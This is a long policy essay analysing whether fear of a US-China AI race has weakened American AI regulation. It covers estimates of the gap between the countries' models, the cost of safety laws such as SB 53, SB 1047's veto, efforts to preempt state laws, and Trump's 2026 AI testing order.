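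In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training models on the outputs of stronger ones, The Next Web reported that month. In July, DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) had described American accusations of intellectual-property theft. If the agencies are right, these companies are working hard to keep up with the leading American models. The distillation is weaker evidence that they could overtake those models, because it depends on having a stronger model, and it is little evidence of what the Chinese state wants.

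China is therefore a serious commercial competitor. Some of its companies want to reach AGI first, but its government has not organised the country around that goal. Aschenbrenner could answer that he expected this, since his warning is about what Chinese leaders will do once they take AGI seriously. China's current plans cannot disprove that prediction, but a sudden concentration of computing power under state control would be a good sign that it was coming true.

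### How large the lead is

Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused the loudest alarm of 2026, though it had caught up with the leading American models in only some kinds of work. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which is building what users see on a website. But on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Government testers reported in UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models on cyber tasks, the kind of work that most worries security officials.

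Several people and organisations have tried to estimate the gap in months. CIO Dive reported an earlier estimate that Sacks gave in June 2025, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) includes one that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave in May 2026. CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The research group Epoch AI has measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones in general ability, and its *Open-weight models* page gives a separate figure for cyber capabilities. Epoch's comparison is only a rough guide to the gap between the countries, although many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

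| Date | Source | What the estimate compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Sacks | American and Chinese models | 3 to 6 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Amodei | The most dangerous cyber capabilities | 6 to 12 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average since January |
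| June 2026 | Sacks | American and Chinese AI | 6 to 9 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of test explains some of the spread. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer figure is probably closer to the truth. Most of these estimates leave out models that companies have built but not released, and the lead among those models could be larger or smaller.

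The US lead is thin, as Sacks believes, but his own estimates fit poorly with his argument. His estimate of the lead rose between June 2025 and June 2026, a year in which Congress failed to block state AI laws and California enacted SB 53, which imposes safety duties on the largest AI developers. Someone who shares Sacks's view could credit the larger lead to the repeal of Biden's order. The two estimates also may not cover the same things. TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models* reported the White House's explanation that the 2025 figure applied only to models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. The estimates are too rough to prove that rules are harmless, but they also give no evidence that rules have shrunk the lead.

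### Whether a thin lead is worth having

Abiri, a law professor, calls the policy of giving up safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice." In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri argues that the policy makes sense only if three conditions hold, and thinks none of them do. A burst of unregulated speed must create a lead that rivals cannot quickly erase, rules must add enough cost or delay to matter, and reaching the frontier first must bring more security than rapid, lightly governed deployment takes away.

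Abiri's main evidence on whether a lead lasts comes from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. In January 2024 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 percent on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. By February 2025 the lead was 1.7 percent. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri argues that this happened because costs fall fast, developers publish many of their models, and researchers take what they know to new employers.

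These figures are out of date, and they exaggerated the convergence even when they were current. When two models both approach full marks on a test, the gap between them has to shrink. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the gap between open and closed models was smallest around January 2025, just when Abiri's series ends. Since then American companies have kept a lead of some months. Chinese developers match each American model fairly soon, but by then a better one exists. Abiri is right that no single advance stays exclusive for long, but that does not rule out Aschenbrenner's scenario of rapid self-improvement.

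Even without superintelligence, a lead of a few months can be valuable. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a later model in Z.ai's series, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. A country whose developers reach such a capability first has time to repair its software, but the lead helps only if someone makes the repairs. Similarly, Aschenbrenner wanted a lead that would allow a six-month pause for safety, and a government unwilling to give up any of its lead will get none of that safety.

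Abiri assesses security over three periods. The main dangers are cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation in the near term, biological weapons in the medium term, and AI that nobody can control in the long term. Abiri argues that at each stage deregulation removes protections, such as the screening of DNA orders, while rivals acquire the same capabilities months later anyway. The argument is strongest for threats that don't depend on who is ahead, such as a terrorist with a downloaded model. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner's fear of a dictator with superintelligence, because getting there first might then matter more than anything else.

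The two share a worry about secrets leaking from American laboratories. Aschenbrenner wants the laboratories locked down, which would probably require regulation. SB 53 already requires large developers to disclose how they protect the weights of unreleased models. A law that prevented a theft could preserve more of the lead than it took away.

### What rules cost

Abiri's case that regulation doesn't slow innovation rests largely on evidence from other industries. A review of 58 studies found that environmental regulation tends to encourage innovation, and Abiri credits California's zero-emission rules with helping to create the modern electric car. But the California rules set a goal for products that took many years to develop. Rules on frontier AI mostly require tests and disclosures, and the dispute is over delays of months. Carmakers could gain in the long run from a standard that slowed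 them for a year, but a year's delay in AI would be longer than most estimates of the American lead.

Abiri's evidence from other fields has problems too. In a passage on "AI-specific regulation," Abiri cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors named clear rules as the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrency. Abiri also cites IBM's report that data standards more than halved its clearance times, but that is a company's account of its own programme. British financial sandboxes did help new firms raise money, but Cruz also cites the sandboxes, as a model for waiving rules. The example supports flexible regulation, which both Abiri and Cruz could accept.

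Sacks's best reply comes from drug approval. Abiri notes that the median American review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. An AI regulator that fast would still take longer than the entire lead Sacks estimated. Abiri also reports that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months, using the case to show that China has its own rules. But the case also shows that approval before release can be slow, even if most leading Chinese models were later approved in weeks.

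Most of the American safety laws in dispute don't require approval, and there is some direct evidence on what they would cost. In November 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander examined SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten. The bills ask the largest companies to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities, report dangerous results and protect whistleblowers. Alexander guessed that the testing might cost $25 million, a thousandth of his low estimate for training GPT-6. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1 percent. He allowed another 1 percent for the next round of proposals.

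Alexander also estimates that America's tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years. At that rate, a 2 percent rise in training costs would shorten the lead by less than a week. These are informal estimates by someone who favours the bills, but even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, the loss would be only a month or two.

Sacks himself explained the 30-day review in Trump's June 2026 order on television, according to Fox's *David Sacks warns overregulation could cost us the AI race to China*. The delays from these reviews need not add up from one model to the next, because a company can keep developing its next model during the review, even though 30 days sounds like a lot when the lead is six to nine months. If Chinese companies are copying American models through distillation, a later release also means they start copying later.

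Rules on the use of AI may matter more. Alexander is much more worried about Colorado's 2024 law, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses to assess AI for discrimination every year, tell people when they use it in decisions, and hear appeals. These duties could put small organisations off AI altogether and slow its spread through the economy, which is where he expects China to do best. He and Cruz largely agree on this.

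Alexander thinks chips matter far more than any of these rules. He cites projections that the United States will add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggles chips, about 10 times as much if smuggling continues, and only around twice as much if Washington lets Nvidia sell advanced chips to China freely. He accuses Sacks of inconsistency for warning about safety rules while working to loosen export controls. Sacks answers that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Anthropic, which also wants democracies to win the race, has argued that their task is largely "to avoid squandering our advantage" and that they should not make it easier for China to catch up. A person can therefore believe in the race and conclude that chip sales, rather than safety rules, are the main way to lose it.

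### The defenders' replies and what would settle the dispute

Opponents of regulation can fairly object that Alexander estimated the burden of only a few modest laws. Companies face all the state bills at once, and nobody has estimated the combined burden. Bret Swanson of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, is more worried about who benefits from regulation. In *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* (2026), he warns of a partnership between government and the largest AI companies "under the guise of safety," and argues that competition is often the best regulation. If he is right, rules could weaken the American industry by protecting its leaders from newcomers, even if they didn't slow those leaders down.

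Another complaint is that government action is unpredictable. In notes to House testimony on 30 June 2026, Chilson (2026) cites an article he wrote with Adam Thierer. In its title, they describe "Whatever Just Happened to Anthropic" as worse than an "FDA for AI." They were referring to that month's export controls, which the Commerce Department lifted after Anthropic added safeguards, according to Zimmermann (2026) in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*. Abiri, who is on the other side of the debate, similarly argues that clear rules set in advance can be faster than sporadic enforcement.

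When Kimi K3 appeared, Sacks warned about regulation, the investor Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy, and the AI critic Gary Marcus asked what American companies had gained from spending about $1 trillion. Chinese successes alone will not show who is right, because people explain them so differently. A better test would track the gap between American and Chinese models on the same private benchmarks for several years and check whether it narrowed after particular rules took effect, allowing for changes in chip exports. Sacks's claim would be hard to maintain if the gap did not narrow, and Alexander's estimate would be badly wrong if it narrowed by several months after a law like SB 53.

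Europe's strict product-liability rules start on 9 December 2026 and will also test the alternative Sacks prefers. For laws already in force, AI developers probably hold the most useful evidence. Each developer knows when a model was ready, when it was released, and how much of the delay was due to a legal requirement rather than its own testing or a shortage of computing power. Companies that say regulation is causing America to lose the race could publish those dates.

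## Two views that question the link between race talk and deregulation

Critics and defenders of race talk mostly agree that fear of losing to China pushes governments towards lighter rules on AI. But race talk may have little effect, because governments deregulate for other reasons, or it may have a strong effect that sometimes leads to stricter rules.

### The same talk under two presidents

Biden's officials talked about beating China much as Trump's do now, but the two administrations treated AI very differently. In October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. By the following July, Defense One (2024) reported, the order had also led to guidance on how agencies should use AI in areas such as government benefits, and to a rule applying anti-discrimination requirements to AI in health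 programmes. Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. If the talk stayed the same, it cannot explain this change in policy by itself.

Race talk does seem to have been fairly constant. The AI Now Institute noted in 2023 that it appealed across party lines. People close to the Biden administration were deeply involved in the work of Eric Schmidt's security commission, according to the Internet Governance Project's *The Narrative* (2021). Vice President JD Vance has since warned that pausing for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", as Lawfare reports.

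By one measure, official alarm about China has eased. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank that wants a harder line on China, complains that Trump's AI Action Plan mentions the country only twice. It adds that the National Security Strategy of November 2025 emphasises China's economic challenge, whereas Trump's first administration treated China as a power trying to overturn the international order. The Action Plan is titled "Winning the Race", so it clearly presents AI as a contest. But the administration that removed Biden's rules was describing China more mildly than Trump's first administration had.

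Tech Policy Press' *The AI Deregulation Agenda Has Helped Create an AI Bubble* points out that, apart from Biden's order, the United States had no significant federal AI regulation before 2025 and left the subject largely to the states, so it is easy to overstate how much regulation changed. Congress passed no general law on AI under either president. Because both the talk and the outcome stayed the same in Congress, the argument from changing policy does not apply there. Race talk could still be one reason Congress has not acted.

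### What else could explain deregulation

Few writers argue outright that race talk hardly matters. The idea is more useful as a test of causal claims. Anyone who says the talk caused a decision needs to show that ideology, money or the government's need for investment would not have led to the same decision without it.

There is good evidence that ideology explains the deregulation. Trump began signalling that he would cancel Biden's AI order soon after Biden signed it, according to Fortune (2024). In July 2024 the Republican Party adopted a platform promising to repeal the order because it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas." The passage on AI doesn't mention China, although elsewhere in the platform Republicans promised to keep out Chinese vehicles and stop China from buying American real estate. They also promised looser rules for cryptocurrency, housing and fossil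 fuels, so they would probably have wanted to deregulate AI even without a foreign rival.

Trump's January 2025 order replacing Biden's policy repeated the platform's phrase "human flourishing", and Fortune (2025) also connected it with Elon Musk's warnings about "woke AI". Adam Thierer, an advocate of light regulation, offered another domestic explanation in R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. He described the platform's promise as a backlash against Biden for making AI policy by executive order instead of leaving it to Congress.

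China did come up in the debate, however. The Washington Examiner reported that critics of Biden's order also thought it endangered American dominance over rivals such as China. Trump's January order, as quoted by the AI Now Institute, made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The causes are hard to separate. Vance, for example, shares his party's dislike of regulation, has ties to Silicon Valley figures who want less of it, and warns about Chinese AI. Campaign money from the industry may also influence politicians like him.

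Governments also depend on companies to invest. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that this dependence gives business a privileged position in any market economy. A government can forbid a company to do something, but it can rarely order one to build a factory or hire workers, so it has to offer incentives. Companies may not need to lobby, because officials know that voters will blame them for lost jobs and so avoid rules that might discourage investment. OpenAI's reported threat to move abroad made the dependence explicit. If Lindblom was right, officials would have worried about losing investment even if China had no AI industry, and would have found another justification for light rules.

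But Lindblom's argument, like the argument about race talk, cannot by itself explain why policy changed in January 2025. Biden needed investment too, so the government's dependence on business was roughly constant, as race talk was. The party in power and its donors did change, so ideology and campaign money better explain the timing.

### Race talk and a willing government

Race talk could be part of the cause of a policy change even if the talk itself stayed the same. It might have little effect on a government that wants AI rules and a large effect on one that already dislikes them, because it gives a government that dislikes them a reason to deregulate that security officials and members of the other party find hard to reject.

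Ryan Hass observes in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* that the Trump administration often cites the race to explain why it limits regulation of AI companies. But a government that would have limited regulation anyway might give the same explanation. Decisions that change while the same party stays in power are better evidence. For example, Trump cancelled a stricter version of the June 2026 testing order hours before he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). His party's ideology did not change between the drafting and the cancellation, so ideology alone is not enough to explain the decision.

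If race talk is a weak cause, federal AI rules should change when the party in power changes, and Chinese successes in AI should make little difference between those changes. Republicans should also treat AI much like industries without a Chinese competitor. But if race talk matters mainly when the government already favors deregulation, a Chinese success should speed up deregulation under Republicans and have much less effect under Democrats.

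Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. If they vote for binding rules while still talking about beating China, race talk does not block regulation on its own. Their votes will be better evidence than which bills become law, because Trump can veto the bills they pass.

### The same fear, different policies

In September 2026 three powerful Americans who worry about China gave different advice on AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge, and that companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wanted to stay ahead, but said that laboratories should be accountable for what they create. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. The difference between these positions is large for American companies, although *US AI 'slow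 down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that Chinese experts saw little difference between the two camps because both want to contain China.

Race talk may therefore influence governments without always pushing them toward deregulation. The Internet Governance Project argues that the race narrative pushes American companies to go faster, but also ties AI to national security, which encourages the government to review and even license their models. AI Frontiers points out that a government expecting AI to decide wars has reason to guard its country's best systems closely.

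China has regulated AI while competing with the United States. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it has introduced more than half a dozen binding national rules on AI, and over the past four years it largely caught up with the United States while having the world's most burdensome AI regulations.

Biden also used security powers to regulate AI. Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act to require companies to report safety tests. In October 2024 he issued a national security memorandum whose title included both American "leadership" in AI and the "safety, security, and trustworthiness" of AI. The memorandum made the government's AI Safety Institute the main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. The AI Now Institute sees the order, the memorandum and Biden's export controls as parts of one policy, meant to spread AI through government and help the industry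 build while holding China back.

Officials could evidently fear losing to China and write safety rules at the same time, but that doesn't show that the fear produced the rules. Time reported that Biden's order was also meant to address threats to civil rights and privacy, and a rule against discrimination in health care has little to do with China. The order's security provisions are better evidence that rivalry can lead to regulation, though officials might have wanted to test dangerous models even without a rival.

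Amodei has used the same fear to argue for both speed and delay. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would advance quickly in AI while keeping key chips from its rivals. The coalition would also secure its supply chains, use AI to gain military superiority, and offer other countries a share of the technology's benefits in return for their support. This plan requires governments to police exports, but the need for speed is an argument against domestic rules that cause delay.

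By November 2026 Amodei wanted a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds the next generation of AI, and Anthropic was already applying a 14-day version to itself, according to Parekh. Amodei still opposes selling China advanced chips. These positions are consistent if, as Aschenbrenner argued, a safe lead leaves time for caution. Amodei's fear of China hardly changed in those two years, so the change in his advice probably had more to do with AI becoming more capable.

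### How a race could produce rules

Smuha (2021), in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*, explained how competition might lead to regulation. People are more willing to use technology they trust, so protective rules can help a country spread AI through its economy. The first country to adopt such rules may also gain an advantage.

Suppose country A sets requirements for AI systems. Its own companies learn to meet them, and companies from country B must do the same to sell there. B's exporters then bear a cost that companies selling only within B avoid, so the exporters lobby their government to impose similar rules on everyone. B eventually copies A's requirements, which A's companies have already paid to meet. Smuha based this scenario on the European Union's data protection law, which many other countries had imitated.

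This works only if A has a large market that is open to foreign trade. Smuha also recognised that countries might instead race to the bottom, adopting as few rules as possible under pressure from industry. In theory, competition between governments produces good rules when companies can easily move to whichever country regulates best. But AI companies need a lot of energy and computing infrastructure, which makes moving expensive, and even governments struggle to compare one another's laws.

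Later evidence gives the first-mover argument only limited support. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, found that the Act's influence abroad does not fit the "Brussels effect" well. In that theory, European rules spread because companies everywhere want access to the European market. Crum thinks "experimentalist governance", in which authorities try different approaches and learn from the results, describes the Act's influence better. Smuha's argument is also mainly about a race for customers, and a government racing to build AGI first would gain much less from consumers' trust.

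### Whether American rules would slow China

Some people think that regulating American companies would slow China down as well. A September 2026 analysis, which ChinaTechNews' *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) summarises without naming its author, compares the United States to a speedboat pulling a Chinese water skier, who has to slow down when the boat does. Chinese developers rely on distillation from American models, which Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment attributes to their limited computing power. According to CSET's *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Helen Toner argued in Foreign Affairs in 2023 that fears about regulation were overblown because Chinese language models relied heavily on American research.

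The comparison exaggerates China's dependence. War on the Rocks (2026) reports that DeepSeek made R1 efficient mainly by changing how it trained the model, and that Moonshot developed its own way of using swarms of AI agents. Ending distillation would slow Chinese progress without stopping it. Chinese companies could also use an American slowdown to catch up with models already on the market. American rules could therefore slow AI everywhere and still shrink the American lead, which would suit only people who fear the technology more than they fear China.

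Many rules don't raise this problem. Sunstein (2026), in *AI Regulation and the China Question*, points out that Americans would not wait for China to act before regulating air pollution from their own power plants, because they would get much of the benefit themselves. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* adds that the government could make it easier to report AI incidents, or clarify who is liable for harm, without slowing American development. Limits on publishing research and sharing model weights would slow foreign developers more than American ones.

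### Who bears the cost of controls

Governments that fear China may prefer those limits. Race talk would then still push policy in one direction, towards more restrictions on foreigners and fewer protections for the public at home. Smuha calls the use of rules as an economic weapon "competition by regulation" and gives the American ban on buying from the Chinese company Huawei as an example. Lancieri's *AI regulation* also examines how countries and companies use AI rules to protect their own interests. Export controls on chips fit this pattern, although they reduce American chipmakers' sales.

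The controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 fit this view less well. The Commerce Department restricted access by foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough and suspended the models for everyone. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that they were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. A rule aimed at foreigners therefore seriously disrupted an American company. Officials may have been reacting to what the models could do as much as to China. After the government restored access, lawmakers and regulators were still considering licensing requirements to keep the most powerful systems from China (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2026). American developers would be the first to need these licences.

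If race talk can push policy either way, we would expect Chinese successes to lead to new restrictions as well as deregulation. Officials worried about theft or cyberattacks would favour controls, while those worried about market share would favour looser rules. If fear of rivals mainly produces rules against them, we would expect governments to keep export and security controls while dropping rules on privacy, discrimination and consumer safety. They would also quickly relax any control that hurt their own companies, as the Commerce Department did in June. A lasting licensing system for American models, adopted mainly to beat China, would be strong evidence that race talk can also lead to strict regulation at home.

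## Whether race talk has weakened AI regulation in the United States

Opponents of AI regulation cited China in nearly every major American dispute over it between 2022 and 2026. They often got what they wanted, but other causes usually explain the outcome at least as well. The best evidence that citing China changed a decision comes from May 2026, when Trump called off an order on AI testing about three hours before the signing ceremony, but he signed nearly the same order 12 days later.

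### The privacy and antitrust bills of 2022

Congress came close to passing two laws on large technology companies in 2022. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have limited the personal data companies could collect and required the largest ones to assess their algorithms for harm. A House committee approved it by 53 votes to 2. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped the biggest platforms from favouring their own products over competitors'. A Senate committee approved it by 16 votes to 6. Neither bill got a vote in the full House or Senate.

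Industry groups had invoked China to oppose both privacy and antitrust laws, in the Chamber of Commerce's warning about privacy rules and the letter on antitrust from twelve former security officials. But the leaders who stopped the privacy bill thought it was too weak. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, objected that it would override California's privacy law without guaranteeing the same protection. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, considered its enforcement inadequate. Because they wanted stricter rules, the warning that privacy rules help China cannot explain their opposition.

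The effect of race talk on the antitrust bill is harder to judge. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, never scheduled a vote and doubted that the bill had enough support to pass. Technology companies paid for a large advertising campaign against it, and some Democrats feared the bill would make it harder for platforms to remove hateful posts. Warnings about China may have lost the bill a few votes, but senators heard them alongside these other objections.

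### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which Transformer describes as the first American proposal to require safety testing of powerful models before their release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI," but the legislature passed the bill.

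Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He argued that the bill could therefore give the public a false sense of security. Newsom did not mention China, but he did point out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

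Worry about losing companies and investment to other states, the kind of dependence on business that Lindblom described, explains Newsom's veto better than fear of China does. A governor would have cared less about a national rivalry than about tax revenue and jobs in his own state. Newsom could have been persuaded by fear of China without mentioning it, but he had little to gain by hiding it, because that fear is respectable in both parties.

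### The repeal of Biden's order and the alarm over DeepSeek

In January 2025 Trump kept his party's promise to repeal Executive Order 14110 and its safety-reporting rules. David Sacks later defended the repeal by citing DeepSeek's R1 model and complaining that Biden had burdened American companies "without asking whether China would do the same."

R1 appeared too late to prompt the repeal, and most Americans noticed it only a week later, when technology shares fell sharply on 27 January. By then Trump had also signed the order that replaced Biden's policy, so the alarm over DeepSeek came too late to influence either order, though it may have helped companies press for further deregulation that spring.

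### The attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House passed the ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of Trump's budget bill, by 215 to 214. Supporters, including Ted Cruz, argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China. The House vote is poor evidence that this argument persuaded anyone, because the bill was mostly about taxes and spending. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the ban and would have opposed it.

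The ban met more resistance in the Senate, where Cruz tied it to federal money for broadband. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop it and defended their states' right to make their own laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz. She then abandoned the deal because she thought it still left children and artists exposed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the ban.

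That margin makes the opposition look larger than it was, since Cruz himself voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. But even though Republicans controlled both houses of Congress, the ban's supporters could not unite their own party by talking about China. Republican leaders tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill that autumn and gave up in early December.

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December he signed an order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. According to *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (Hendrix, 2025), he told reporters at the signing that AI was a strategic priority and that companies needed a central source of approval. The order openly used the language of a contest: "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome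 regulation" (quoted in PJ Media's *At the Last Minute, Trump Pulls AI Executive Order*, 2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Conceptual Redline of Draft AI Executive Order and Final Order* shows that an earlier draft opened by linking AI leadership to national security and "dominance across many domains".

Trump's other reasons for the order do not depend on China. Companies would want one set of rules instead of fifty even if they had no foreign competitors. The order's example of a harmful state law was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which Trump said might force AI models to give false results. That complaint is closer to the Republican platform's attack on "Radical Leftwing ideas" than to concern about Chinese laboratories. The China argument had not persuaded Congress, but Trump used it to justify doing part of what Congress had not done.

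A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the White House still needed Congress. The law professor Olivier Sylvain, whom Hendrix interviewed, predicted that the order would be "DOA" (dead on arrival) in court. In March 2026 the White House again asked for a federal law to override the states, citing competitiveness, according to PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026).

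### The testing order of May and June 2026

Trump's order on AI testing began with alarm about Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic said Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the danger, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

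Officials settled on a much milder draft. The National Security Agency (NSA) would set a threshold for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government would use the time to find and fix weaknesses in software.

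The White House invited the heads of AI companies to a signing ceremony on Thursday 21 May. Officials had already briefed Sacks, who had left his White House post but still advised Trump, and he had indicated that he could accept the draft, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. Late on Wednesday he began to object that a future administration could make the voluntary reviews compulsory. On Thursday morning he called Trump without telling White House staff. He warned that the order would slow innovation and hurt the country in its race with China, according to Politico and other outlets cited in *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026).

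Accounts differ on who else lobbied. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk said Trump had called him only after declining to sign the order, and Meta said the same about Zuckerberg. According to Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*, the objectors succeeded because they could appeal to officials who already wanted AI to develop faster, including some at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. OpenAI supported the order, so the industry was not united against it.

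Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. His stated reason was that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody," and he did not want to endanger that lead.

Anonymous sources gave other explanations for the delay. One told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was something only "doomers" wanted. Some sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. But *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that some executives were already flying to Washington when the White House cancelled.

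#### What changed before Trump signed

Trump signed the order privately on 2 June. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences between the leaked draft and the signed order: a shorter period of government access and a small change to the Commerce Department's role. The table compares the draft, as PPC Land and BGR describe it, with the signed text in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

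| Provision | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation by companies | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing | Not authorised | Not authorised |
| Who decides which models qualify | NSA director | NSA director |
| Who leads the clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | Treasury |
| Commerce Department's role | Head of its standards institute advises | Commerce secretary advises, through the head of the institute |

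Some reports credited the lobbyists with more than this. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, had pushed for the clause against mandatory licensing, and that Sacks had secured a voluntary framework. Both provisions were already in the May draft, so Sacks' call on 21 May did not produce them, though he may have won them earlier.

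Just Security pointed out that the 30-day period comes before a model's release to trusted partners, who might then have the model to themselves indefinitely. The public could therefore wait much longer than 30 days, but only if the developer agreed. Many reports instead described the period as a review before public release.

People close to the dispute disagreed about who had won. Sacks called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, considered it a minor win for the industry. In his view, Sacks had delayed the order but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway."

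The signed order also added to federal oversight, at least formally. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, described it as a fundamental change from the administration's hands-off approach. Democratic Senator Mark Warner called it a "rehash" of proposals in Biden's order and several bills. CSIS expected little practical change, because most leading developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release.

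#### Whether China was the reason

The revision helps test the different explanations. If Trump had only been waiting for the chief executives, nobody would have needed to change the text. If he simply hated regulation, it is strange that he signed nearly the same order 12 days later. The licensing clause stayed the same, so fear that voluntary review would become compulsory does not explain the revision. Nor do the questions some people in the industry had raised about the Treasury's leading role, which also stayed the same.

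The main change was to the length of the possible delay, so delay was probably the objection that mattered. It would concern someone who feared that China would catch up, but also a company that wanted to start selling its model sooner. Some companies had asked for a limit of 14 days, and others worried that a 90-day wait would stop them from sharing models with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

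There is some evidence that officials took the China argument seriously in private. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) reports that, after the cancellation, two senior officials told Politico the White House had split into three camps, one of which wanted lighter regulation to help the industry compete with China. Sacks reportedly used the argument in his call, and Trump repeated it within hours. But Trump had never been keen on the order, so the China argument more likely gave him a reason to act on his doubts than changed his mind.

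Race talk was therefore probably one cause of both the postponement and the shorter access period. Its effect on regulation was still small, because the government lost up to 60 days of access to models that companies did not have to share.

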